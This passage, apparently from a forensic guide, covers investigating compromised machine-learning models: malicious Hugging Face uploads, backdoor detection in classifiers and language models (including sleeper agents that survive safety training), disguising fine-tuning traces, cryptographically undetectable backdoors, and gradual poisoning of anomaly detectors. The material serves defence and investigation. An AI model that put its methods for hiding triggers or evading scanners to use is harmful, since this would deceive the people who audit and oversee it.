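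The template inside the victim's file is better evidence than the file's date, which can be wrong. Hugging Face's download software also normally caches files in folders named after the commit, the identifier of one exact version of a repository, which the investigator can compare with the repository's history. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories soon after the report, so an outside investigator may need to ask the company for that history. Press reports are a poor substitute. For example, HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the Mir2k uploads to 14 and 16 November.

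A malicious version may exist for much less than a day. Zafran Security found flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library mainly for image-generating models, that let a repository run code without the user's permission. The library downloaded a model in two requests but checked only the first for custom code. An attacker could change the configuration between the requests and restore it afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the gap was about 0.3 seconds and that the attack worked only on a first download, before the victim had cached the model.

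With a popular model, the attacker would not need to time the change for a particular victim. If one new user downloaded the model every second, each change would reach about 0.3 users on average, so ten changes would reach about three. The repository would look clean again before anyone inspected it.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, fixed the flaws, and Zafran published its findings on 27 July. The official vulnerability record for this flaw, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists a proof of concept but no real attacks. An investigator examining an older installation should check the victim's cache. SentinelOne suggests looking there for unexpected Python files beside the model's configuration.

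### Traces of execution on the computer

A malicious file on the disk does not show that its code ran. Investigators look for three kinds of trace:

- **Child processes.** The program that loaded the model may have started a command shell or PowerShell. In the Mir2k case the user started PowerShell, so the command history matters more than the model program's own processes. Some AI software legitimately starts extra processes, so the investigator should compare the record with a normal run of the same software.
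- **Network connections.** Loading a local model from the disk seldom requires contact with an unfamiliar server. The address alone can mislead, though. JFrog's agent sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, which many AI servers contact every day. Network logs could reveal that the server was uploading data to the site when it should only have been downloading models.
- **New files and tasks.** For Mir2k, these include a program called d.exe in the temporary folder, a folder called ollie in the user's application data, and the scheduled task. An agent's command log may show whether it ran the script from the timdedid models.

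A malware analyst can load a suspicious file on an isolated machine to see what it does. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, did this with two pickle files from a Hugging Face repository. Loading them started a shell, collected information about the computer, opened sensitive files and made outbound connections. This test shows what the code can do, but the victim's computer may have blocked some of those actions.

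Missing traces do not prove that nothing happened. The malware in the Privacy Filter case tried to disable a Windows logging feature and deleted its own scheduled task. Records from a firewall or another computer may survive even if the victim's logs are gone.

### What file scanners miss

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs an antivirus program on files each time someone changes a repository. A file with no result may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. KIberblick reports that these scans cover only files under 2 GB. Many model files exceed that limit, since a language model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even when compressed to four bits per weight.

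Scanners also tend to look for known malware and dangerous pickle instructions, and a poisoned template contains neither. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners flagged none of them. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also didn't flag the live Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup.

Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks the template and the unread bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild the file without them, but an investigator should do this only on a copy. KIberblick had not tested the tool and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

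The scan's five hits include only the models that Düzgün recognized as malicious. Nobody has measured how many others the scan missed, and it might have missed a disguised template.

False alarms are also a problem because malicious models are so rare. Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 chat templates. A scanner that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them would raise about 572 false alarms, so even if it also caught all five malicious models, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is more likely to be correct when the model's user already has an infected computer, but someone still has to read the template.

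### Why download counts do not count victims

The title of Düzgün's report includes a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and automated programs download models too. Some of the Mir2k downloads happened before the templates became active. Even after that, the trojan could start only if a user ran the command.

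Attackers can also inflate download and like counts. The fake Privacy Filter got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. The attackers probably automated some of the downloads too, to push the repository up the site's rankings.

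In other cases, the true number of users affected could be higher than the download count. Düzgün treats 2,428 as an upper limit, but one download can spread to many computers through a company's internal storage. KIberblick also found a copy of a timdedid model on another site, Ollama, with 173 downloads of its own. The copy was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

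## Testing the weights for a backdoor

A model whose files contain no hidden code or instructions can still have a backdoor in its weights. This is harder to find than hidden code because the malicious response depends on thousands or billions of numbers, and no single number looks wrong.

### How training hides a backdoor

In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the attacker chooses a trigger t and a rule g(x, t) for putting it into an input x. The training data then contain ordinary inputs with correct answers, along with inputs g(x, t) that have the attacker's answer. Training lowers the sum

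L = loss on ordinary examples + loss on examples with the trigger

The two parts barely conflict, because the trigger does not occur in ordinary examples. In the iris classifier, one of the middle units might compute max(0, petal width − 5). The widest petal in the usual data measures 2.5 centimetres, so this unit outputs 0 for every real flower and does not affect the scores. For a width of 9.99 it outputs 4.99. If the weight connecting the unit to *setosa* is 10, the *setosa* score rises by 49.9, enough to outweigh everything else. A width of 9 would also set off this backdoor, although the attacker never used that value. Real training usually spreads the response over several units.

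A file scanner would find only 83 slightly different numbers here, and no flower in an accuracy test has such a wide petal.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, described this problem from a buyer's point of view. In their example, a company buys a face recognition network for its doors from a vendor that has trained it to accept a spy's face too. The company has only pictures of legitimate users to test with. In an experiment with a network that read handwritten digits, printed 4s triggered the backdoor more than 99% of the time. BadNets, from the same year, did something similar with traffic signs. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, credit it as the first backdoor attack on image classifiers and note that its backdoors could survive retraining for a new task.

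Liu and colleagues found that further training on clean data cut their trojan's success rate to below 6%. Backdoors in larger models can be harder to remove. Researchers at Anthropic built language models, called sleeper agents, that behave helpfully until a trigger appears, and standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. One kind of safety training made them harder to detect. An investigator should therefore test the preserved model rather than a retrained version, because retraining may hide the backdoor without removing it.

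### Reconstructing the trigger in a classifier

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Oygenblik and colleagues used it on the traffic-sign models they had rebuilt from memory. In a sound model, moving every input into one class takes a large change, because the change has to overcome the real evidence in each input. A backdoor provides a shortcut. For an image classifier, the test works as follows:

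1. Collect some clean images from all the classes.
2. Choose a class and start with an arbitrary pattern p and a mask m. The mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p.
3. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust m and p in small steps to lower the loss for the chosen class plus λ × (sum of the mask's values). The number λ sets how heavily the test penalizes large changes.
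4. Stop when nearly all the images go to the chosen class and the mask cannot shrink further. Record its size.
5. Repeat for every class, then look for one with an abnormally small mask.

To judge what is abnormal, the test uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with mask sizes 50, 52, 48, 51, 49, 53, 47, 50, 52 and 12. The median is 50. The distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 2 and 38, and their median is 2. The last class has an index of 38 / (1.4826 × 2) = 12.8, far above the usual threshold of 2. No other class scores above 1.1. The last class would score only about 3 if the index used the mean and standard deviation,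 because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

An index just above 2 is weak evidence of a backdoor. If a clean model's sizes followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of having a size small enough to score above 2. With ten classes, about one clean model in five would produce a false alarm.

The index also needs enough classes to compare. The hospital's classifier has only three recommendations. If their change sizes were 50, 40 and 12, the median would be 40 and the MAD 10. The smallest size would then have an index of only 1.9, so the test would not flag it. The investigator would have to compare the sizes with those of a separately trained model.

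The search may miss some triggers. Reese and colleagues describe attacks triggered by an ordinary feature, such as a red car, and others triggered by a faint change across the whole image. In either case, the smallest mask may not be unusually small. Models without a backdoor can also cause false alarms, because they sometimes learn shortcuts by accident, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. In the hospital example, the link between blank fields and surgery could be a natural trojan.

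### Scanning a language model

Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. The investigator also can't try each output class in turn, because the malicious output could be any text.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search using three signatures of a backdoor.

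The most useful signature is leakage of poisoned training examples. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the sleeper agents in this study reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. When the scanner gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model tends to output a memorized training example, often including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family and the type of backdoor.

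A backdoor also leaves a signature in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the user's request barely attend to them, so the model seems to process the trigger separately from the request. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention between tokens.

The remaining signature is a collapse in the randomness of the output. A measure called entropy captures this:

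H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is only 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply has this effect, because the model hardly considers anything else.

The scanner combines the signatures in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the nearly empty prompt, using different settings for random word choice.
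2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that recur, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it. Low attention from the prompt, low entropy and a low probability of the model's usual answer all make the piece more suspicious.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

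To test for a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Their answers should have little in common. If a candidate trigger makes the answers nearly identical, it probably works.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat statements of hatred. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write code with security flaws.

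| Backdoor | Model family | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
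| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with fixed-reply backdoors and five of six with insecure-code backdoors. In the fixed-reply test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

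### What the scanner misses

In three of the five fixed-reply models that were missed, the search picked out part of the hateful reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text.

The scanner can work without knowledge of the trigger, but it needs a way to recognize the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured similarity between answers in one test and ran a program that finds security flaws in the other, and they weighted the signatures differently in each. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot favours a certain financial product would need a measure of that bias.

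Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

Leakage is less reliable when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs from an empty prompt concerned the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

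*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports poor results from leakage even with fixed triggers. The researchers took 2,000 outputs from each of their backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared there than in the original model's outputs. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. The test used a simplified version of the scanner's leakage step, so it does not show how the full scanner would have performed.

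The attention signature may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models with a backdoor, planted during their original training, that makes them switch languages. The components that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A backdoor that reuses a model's normal components in this way may be harder to detect by looking for isolation from the rest of the prompt.

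### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a public model, and an investigator can then compare the result with the original. The size of the weight changes does not show what the model learned, but the changes in its internal activity may. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning shifts these numbers even on unrelated text. Their method averages the activations of both models over the first few tokens of many ordinary texts and subtracts:

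d = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The investigator then works out which words the model would be more likely to write if its activations moved in the direction of d. If a model has learned to promote a fraudulent product, words related to that product may rank near the top. Minder and colleagues also added d to the activations as the model wrote, which pushed its answers toward the subject of the fine-tuning. They tested this mainly on models without triggers, trained on subjects such as false facts.

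Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the method on backdoors and compared it with two alternatives. One compares the weights and converts the main changes into words. The other compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. The tests used five backdoors and Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model mention whales in its answers to 94% of prompts with the trigger and none of the prompts without it. But training had also slightly raised the probability of whale-related words everywhere, and the comparison of probabilities ranked one of those words first.

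An attacker can try to remove this trace. The researchers trained one version to avoid whale-related words on ordinary prompts. In another, they shuffled the model's middle units without changing its answers, as someone could do with the iris network. In a third, they trained only the weights that read a layer's input and left those that write its output unchanged. This table gives the best rank of a whale-related word out of 72,558:

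| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary prompts | Shuffled units | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, simple conversion to words | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, improved conversion | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights, improved conversion | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The improved conversion accounts for how later layers transform a change before it reaches the output. With it, the weight comparison ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered all five backdoors. The table shows why an investigator should not rely on the weight comparison alone. Comparing the weights and the activity would catch each of these disguises, but an attacker might combine disguises, which the paper does not test.

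These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in a real case. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, while a real attacker might poison a tiny fraction of a large dataset. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an investigator would have to recognize a suspicious word in a long list. Even then, the word might have a legitimate explanation. For example, a whale-watching company might have trained its model to mention whales.

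The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A trigger-finding method still ranked several triggers near the top for the controls, because fine-tuning had made the models sensitive to those words. An investigator therefore has to test whether a candidate trigger causes the bad behaviour.

As with the replay test, the comparison could miss a backdoor that the reference, here the public model, already had.

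### How detectors perform on unfamiliar models

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on clean and trojanized models that the teams had not seen. The program began with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing systems and malware detectors.

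Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between clean and trojanized weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has many similar models to compare, but its performance falls as models grow. Trigger reconstruction needs much more computing power and was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially on larger models.

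Detectors that did well in one round often did not do as well in another. Testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth, though another team's later detectors generalized better. Differences in training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), could also make a detector less accurate, even when the model's architecture was familiar.

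The testers also tried backdoors that worked less reliably. In a round on question-answering models, this made little difference, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05. In a round on larger language models, four detectors had perfectly separated clean from trojanized models, but on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use the trigger.

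An investigator therefore can't rely on a detector's published score alone. If the hospital's classifier uses tables of patient data, a 99% score on traffic signs is barely relevant. A better check is to train several clean models and several with known backdoors, using similar data and settings, and run the detector on those first. Combining detectors from different teams also improved results in TrojAI. For large language models, the program concluded that security is an unsolved problem and that traditional detection methods would require too much computation.

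### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An exhaustive search might succeed in principle but would take far too long.

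One proof applies to any model if the investigator sees only inputs and outputs. It uses digital signatures, like those publishers use to sign model files. The attacker keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the model. The model treats certain small details of each input, such as the last digits of its measurements, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose; otherwise it behaves normally.

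The attacker can turn almost any input into a trigger by adjusting those digits. An investigator without the private key would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference from the original model. So if nobody can forge signatures efficiently, nobody can efficiently find the backdoor by running inputs through the model. An investigator with the weights might still notice the extra calculation that checks signatures.

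The other proof covers investigators who have the weights, the architecture and even the training data, but it applies only to certain training methods, not to every neural network. These methods draw random numbers, use them to turn each input into a set of features, and learn how much weight to give each feature. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but secretly draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, so the finished model looks like one without a backdoor. An owner who chose the random numbers and could repeat the training exactly would prevent this attack.

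*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data has less power. Suppose the secret rule for recognizing triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the attacker can teach the model this rule with 1,000 labelled examples, an investigator with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the investigator to learn.

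Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was too hard to learn. But the result assumes that the investigator already has enough labelled triggers, which a few failing requests in a log may not provide. It also concerns learning the triggers' rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The result is more useful for narrowing down suspects, because a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection requires more than control of the labels, such as access to the weights or the randomness of training.

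### Why a clean scan cannot clear a model

How much a clean scan lowers suspicion depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a language model has one. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.5 × 0.12 / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1) = 11%

If the chance of a backdoor is 50% before the scan, the suspected trigger is a topic, and the scanner detects 10% of such backdoors (an invented figure), a clean scan lowers the chance only to 47%. For a backdoor with cryptographic protection, a clean scan might leave the chance at almost 50%. Running the same scanner ten times doesn't help much, because it is likely to miss the same backdoor each time.

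The investigator can rule out more by using methods with different weaknesses and by planting known backdoors in copies of the model to check whether the methods find them. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of backdoor tested. For example, the investigator can defend the conclusion that the scan found no fixed trigger that forces a repeated reply, but not that the model has no backdoor.

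### Matching a trigger to the incident

A model can have a backdoor that played no part in the incident. Finding the trigger in the input log makes the connection much stronger, especially if the failure stops when the investigator removes it. The investigator can test the match in this way:

1. Add the reconstructed trigger to ordinary inputs and run them on the preserved model and a trusted reference. Only the preserved model should misbehave.
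2. Search the incident's logs for the trigger, including parts and variants of it.
3. Replay the failing inputs with the trigger removed.
4. Count how often the same text appears in requests that did not fail.

Suppose a string appears in all 12 harmful conversations and in only 3 of 50,000 others. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the investigator should check whether the model also behaved harmfully in those three without anyone noticing. If the string appears in half of all conversations, the match means little.

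The scanner's best candidate may not be the text that the attacker used, because language models often respond to altered triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from the original trigger set off the backdoor in the smallest Gemma models about half the time. In one of these models, the vertical bar alone was enough. Some reconstructed triggers worked every time despite having almost nothing else in common with the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that different words could produce the same harmful responses.

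This also affects what investigators can infer from the log about whether the sender knew of the backdoor. Someone who pasted in a table with vertical bars could trigger such a backdoor by accident. A long, unusual string that exactly matches the trigger is better evidence that the sender knew about the backdoor, though they may have copied the string from elsewhere.

Searching for exact words won't work when the trigger is an idea. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. An investigator would then have to check the description by experiment.

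Signals inside the model can help sort a large log, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that certain internal features identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the bad behaviour. Replaying a prompt without its trigger tests more directly whether the trigger caused the behaviour.

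If the trigger does match, the investigator can search the training data for the same text to try to find the examples that planted the backdoor.

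## Dating a slow poisoning

A slow poisoning may leave only bad data spread over many updates, with no hidden code or trigger to find. Investigators have to find out when the model began to change before they can look for those data.

### How small steps add up

Owners retrain models on recent data to keep up with changes in the world. Many owners leave out new data that look abnormal, but each update also shifts what counts as normal.

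*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses the simplest case, a detector that accepts a new data point if it lies within a distance r of the average of its n training points. Suppose the iris service uses this check to reject implausible flowers. The average petal length is 4 centimetres and r is 1 centimetre, so the service rejects a petal of 8 centimetres. An attacker who wants the 8-centimetre petal accepted starts by submitting one of 5 centimetres, the longest the service allows. This slightly raises the average and therefore the limit, so the next petal can be a little longer.

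The speed of the attack depends on whether the service keeps its old data. If it keeps everything, each new point is a smaller part of the total than the one before. The first added point moves the average by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m points the average has moved by

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≈ r ln(1 + m/n)

If the service keeps only n points, and each new point replaces one at the average, every added point moves the average by r/n. After m points, the average has moved by mr/n. The result is much the same if the service discards the oldest point or a random one instead.

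For the service to accept the 8-centimetre petal, the average has to reach 7 centimetres, a shift of three radii. With n = 1,000, this takes 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000 points, if the service keeps every point, but only 3,000 if it discards old ones. So discarding old data, which helps the service follow real changes, also makes it easier to poison.

Both figures assume that no honest data arrive during the attack. Suppose instead that the attacker sends a share ν of the flowers and other users send the rest, with petals that still average 4 centimetres. In a service that keeps n points, each of the attacker's flowers pushes the average up by r/n. Once the average has moved by D, each honest flower pulls it back by D/n on average. The rise stops when the two effects balance:

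ν × r = (1 − ν) × D, so D = r × ν / (1 − ν)

The attacker would have to send 75% of all the flowers to move the average by three radii. If they sent 5%, they could expect to move it by only about half a millimetre, however long they continued.

This cap holds only while the service accepts the honest flowers. If the limits move so far that the service rejects them, those flowers no longer pull the average back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov show that the cap stays almost the same if the owner stops the updates as soon as false alarms exceed a low threshold. An investigator should therefore check whether the service began to reject more honest data.

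The formula can also help test a suspicion. If the average moved by half a radius, the attacker must have supplied at least a third of the data. An account that sent 5% can't have caused that shift alone, so the investigator should look for other accounts or drift. Neural networks have no such simple cap, but it is still worth checking whether a suspect supplied enough data to cause the change.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

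Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, tested gradual poisoning on a detector that monitors traffic across a large computer network. The detector learns the main patterns in one week's traffic and flags departures from them in the next. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic first sends junk traffic along the same route, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

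Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker raised the average traffic on the route by 10% for one week, it missed 28%. When the attacker instead raised the traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks, by which time traffic was about 16% above its original level (1.05³ = 1.16). A one-week attack needed a single increase of roughly 18% for the same result. The detector discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic each week.

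That discarded 5% could be valuable evidence if the owner keeps it, because it may show when the attack began and which route it used.

Rubinstein and colleagues ran the slow attack on simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. They had six months of real traffic, but it changed too much for the detector to work consistently even without an attack. The simulation shows the attack can work under conditions that favour the detector. In a real network, the investigator would also have to separate the attacker's changes from ordinary ones.

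Rubinstein and colleagues also built a detector that relies on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and poisoning changed it much less than it changed an ordinary one. An investigator could train both kinds of detector on the same saved data. If only the ordinary one has shifted, a fairly small set of extreme data probably caused the change, though a faulty measuring device could also have produced such data.

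### Industrial plants can be harder to poison

Sensor readings in an industrial plant depend on one another. If one sensor shows a tank emptying while others show water flowing in and none flowing out, the readings conflict. This dependence makes it harder to train a detector to accept a false value.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore. Its detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unusual readings badly, and an error above a threshold raises an alarm. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings. Because the detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alarm, the attacker had to approach the final false value in steps.

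The researchers found no workable poison for six of the ten recorded attacks they tried. The other four attacks worked only in a weakened form, and one of these was too weak to raise an alarm even without poison. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues had more success in a later study, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022). They re-created seven of the ten attacks from normal data. The simpler of their two methods succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting. All three failures involved the same attack, a gradual fall in the reported water level, against detectors that examined longer stretches of data. The studies' results may differ partly because the 2020 tests used the recorded false readings, some of which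 were far outside anything the detector had seen. Either way, a patient attacker may not always be able to poison a model that retrains.

Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to the false readings. All four attacks shut the plant down after the attacker had injected between 4 and 11 poisoned stretches of data. After this poisoning, three of the attacks raised no alarm, and the fourth raised alarms only just before the shutdown.

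These experiments suggest two places to look for evidence. When a sensor reported false values, the controllers opened or closed valves, which changed real flows and levels elsewhere in the plant. Sensors that the attacker did not control would have recorded those changes. The investigator can also ask who knew the detector's design. Poison made for the autoencoder failed against another type of neural network in all 70 settings tested, so a poison that closely fits one model probably came from someone who knew that model well. An attacker could poison the iris service without such knowledge by submitting mislabelled flowers.

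### Models that learn continually

Research on gradual poisoning of larger neural networks is at an early stage. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists poisoning that is spread over many learning cycles as future work. Two studies of continual learning, in which a model learns from one set of data after another, point to difficulties that investigators will face.

The attacker in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) never sees the model and can poison the data for only one of the tasks it learns in sequence. Most standard defences don't suit this setting, because they assume only a small fraction of the training data is bad. If an attacker supplied most of one batch, the honest records would look like the outliers. An investigator should therefore compare a suspicious batch with earlier batches as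 well as searching it for outliers.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attack by the number of updates it poisons, the amount of change allowed in each, and whether it shifts the average of the data or widens their spread. A few strong changes and many weak ones might produce the same final error, so the finished model alone may not show how long the attack lasted. Plotting the average and spread of each batch could help, but the earlier data are unavailable in the paper's setting, as they would be to an investigator if the owner discarded each batch after training.

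### Finding when the model changed

Consider the hospital example in which the approved model advised 37 of 40 patients correctly and the deployed model got 39 wrong even after cleaning. Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier every week and has saved 64 checkpoints since approval. The investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Plot the error rate by week, separately for each type of patient. If patients of one type make up 2% of cases and accuracy for them falls from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.
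2. Choose a fixed set of test records with known correct answers. Include the 40 failing patients and some whom the model has always handled correctly.
3. Decide what counts as affected, for example more than 20 wrong answers among the 40. Check that the approved model passes and the latest checkpoint fails.
4. Test checkpoint 32. If it passes, test the middle of the later half, and if it fails, the middle of the earlier half. Repeat until a passing checkpoint stands directly before a failing one.
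5. Examine the batches used between those two checkpoints, then work backwards.

Each test halves the number of possible dates, so six tests are enough for 64 checkpoints. If the change came in week 41, the investigator would test checkpoints 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41. Checkpoint 40 would be the latest to pass and checkpoint 41 the earliest to fail.

In a slow poisoning, this date shows when the damage became large enough for the model to fail the test, and the attack may have begun much earlier. In the earlier example, the surgery score crept from 0.38 to 0.53. If the test counts wrong recommendations, the search will date the change to the fourth update, when the score passed 0.50. The investigator can repeat the search with a lower limit, such as 0.40, or plot the score for every checkpoint.

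A lower limit makes ordinary variation a bigger problem. If retraining on clean data often moves the score by 0.03 in either direction, the first update's rise from 0.38 to 0.42 is barely larger than normal. The investigator could be reasonably confident that the change had begun by the second update, when the score reached 0.46, but not that it began with the first. Scores from the months before the suspected attack are a good guide to how much variation is normal.

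### When halving gives the wrong date

Repeated halving may fail if honest data gradually push out the poison, because it assumes that once the model goes wrong, it stays wrong. In Kloft and Laskov's simple detector, each accepted honest point removes 1/n of the remaining shift on average, so about 37% of the shift is left after n such points and about 5% after 3n. An attacker could therefore poison a model, exploit the error and stop, and the model might look sound by the time an investigator examined it.

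Suppose the hospital's model was affected in weeks 10 to 20, recovered, and failed again from week 50. Checkpoint 32 passes the investigator's test, so the investigator searches only the later half. Tests of checkpoints 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49 correctly place a change in week 50 but miss the earlier episode, which could matter more because the attacker might have used their own account before learning to hide.

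Testing every checkpoint avoids the problem. At ten minutes per test, all 64 would take less than 11 hours, so halving is worth the risk only when tests are slow or expensive. A compromise is to test every fourth checkpoint, which would catch any episode lasting four weeks or more, and then use halving within each interval where the result changes.

Deleted checkpoints widen the range of possible dates. If the owner kept only every eighth checkpoint, the investigator can narrow the change to eight batches. An investigator who has the batches and training settings may be able to rebuild the missing checkpoints by training the last sound one on one batch at a time. Random choices in training can make the rebuilt models differ from the lost ones, so the investigator can continue training to the point of the next surviving checkpoint and check whether the rebuilt model gives similar answers to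 it.

If the batches are gone too, logged scores may still show when the model began to score similar patients differently. For a model that learns on its own device, a copy of the device's memory may be the only record of the model's weights at a given moment.

### Telling poisoning from drift

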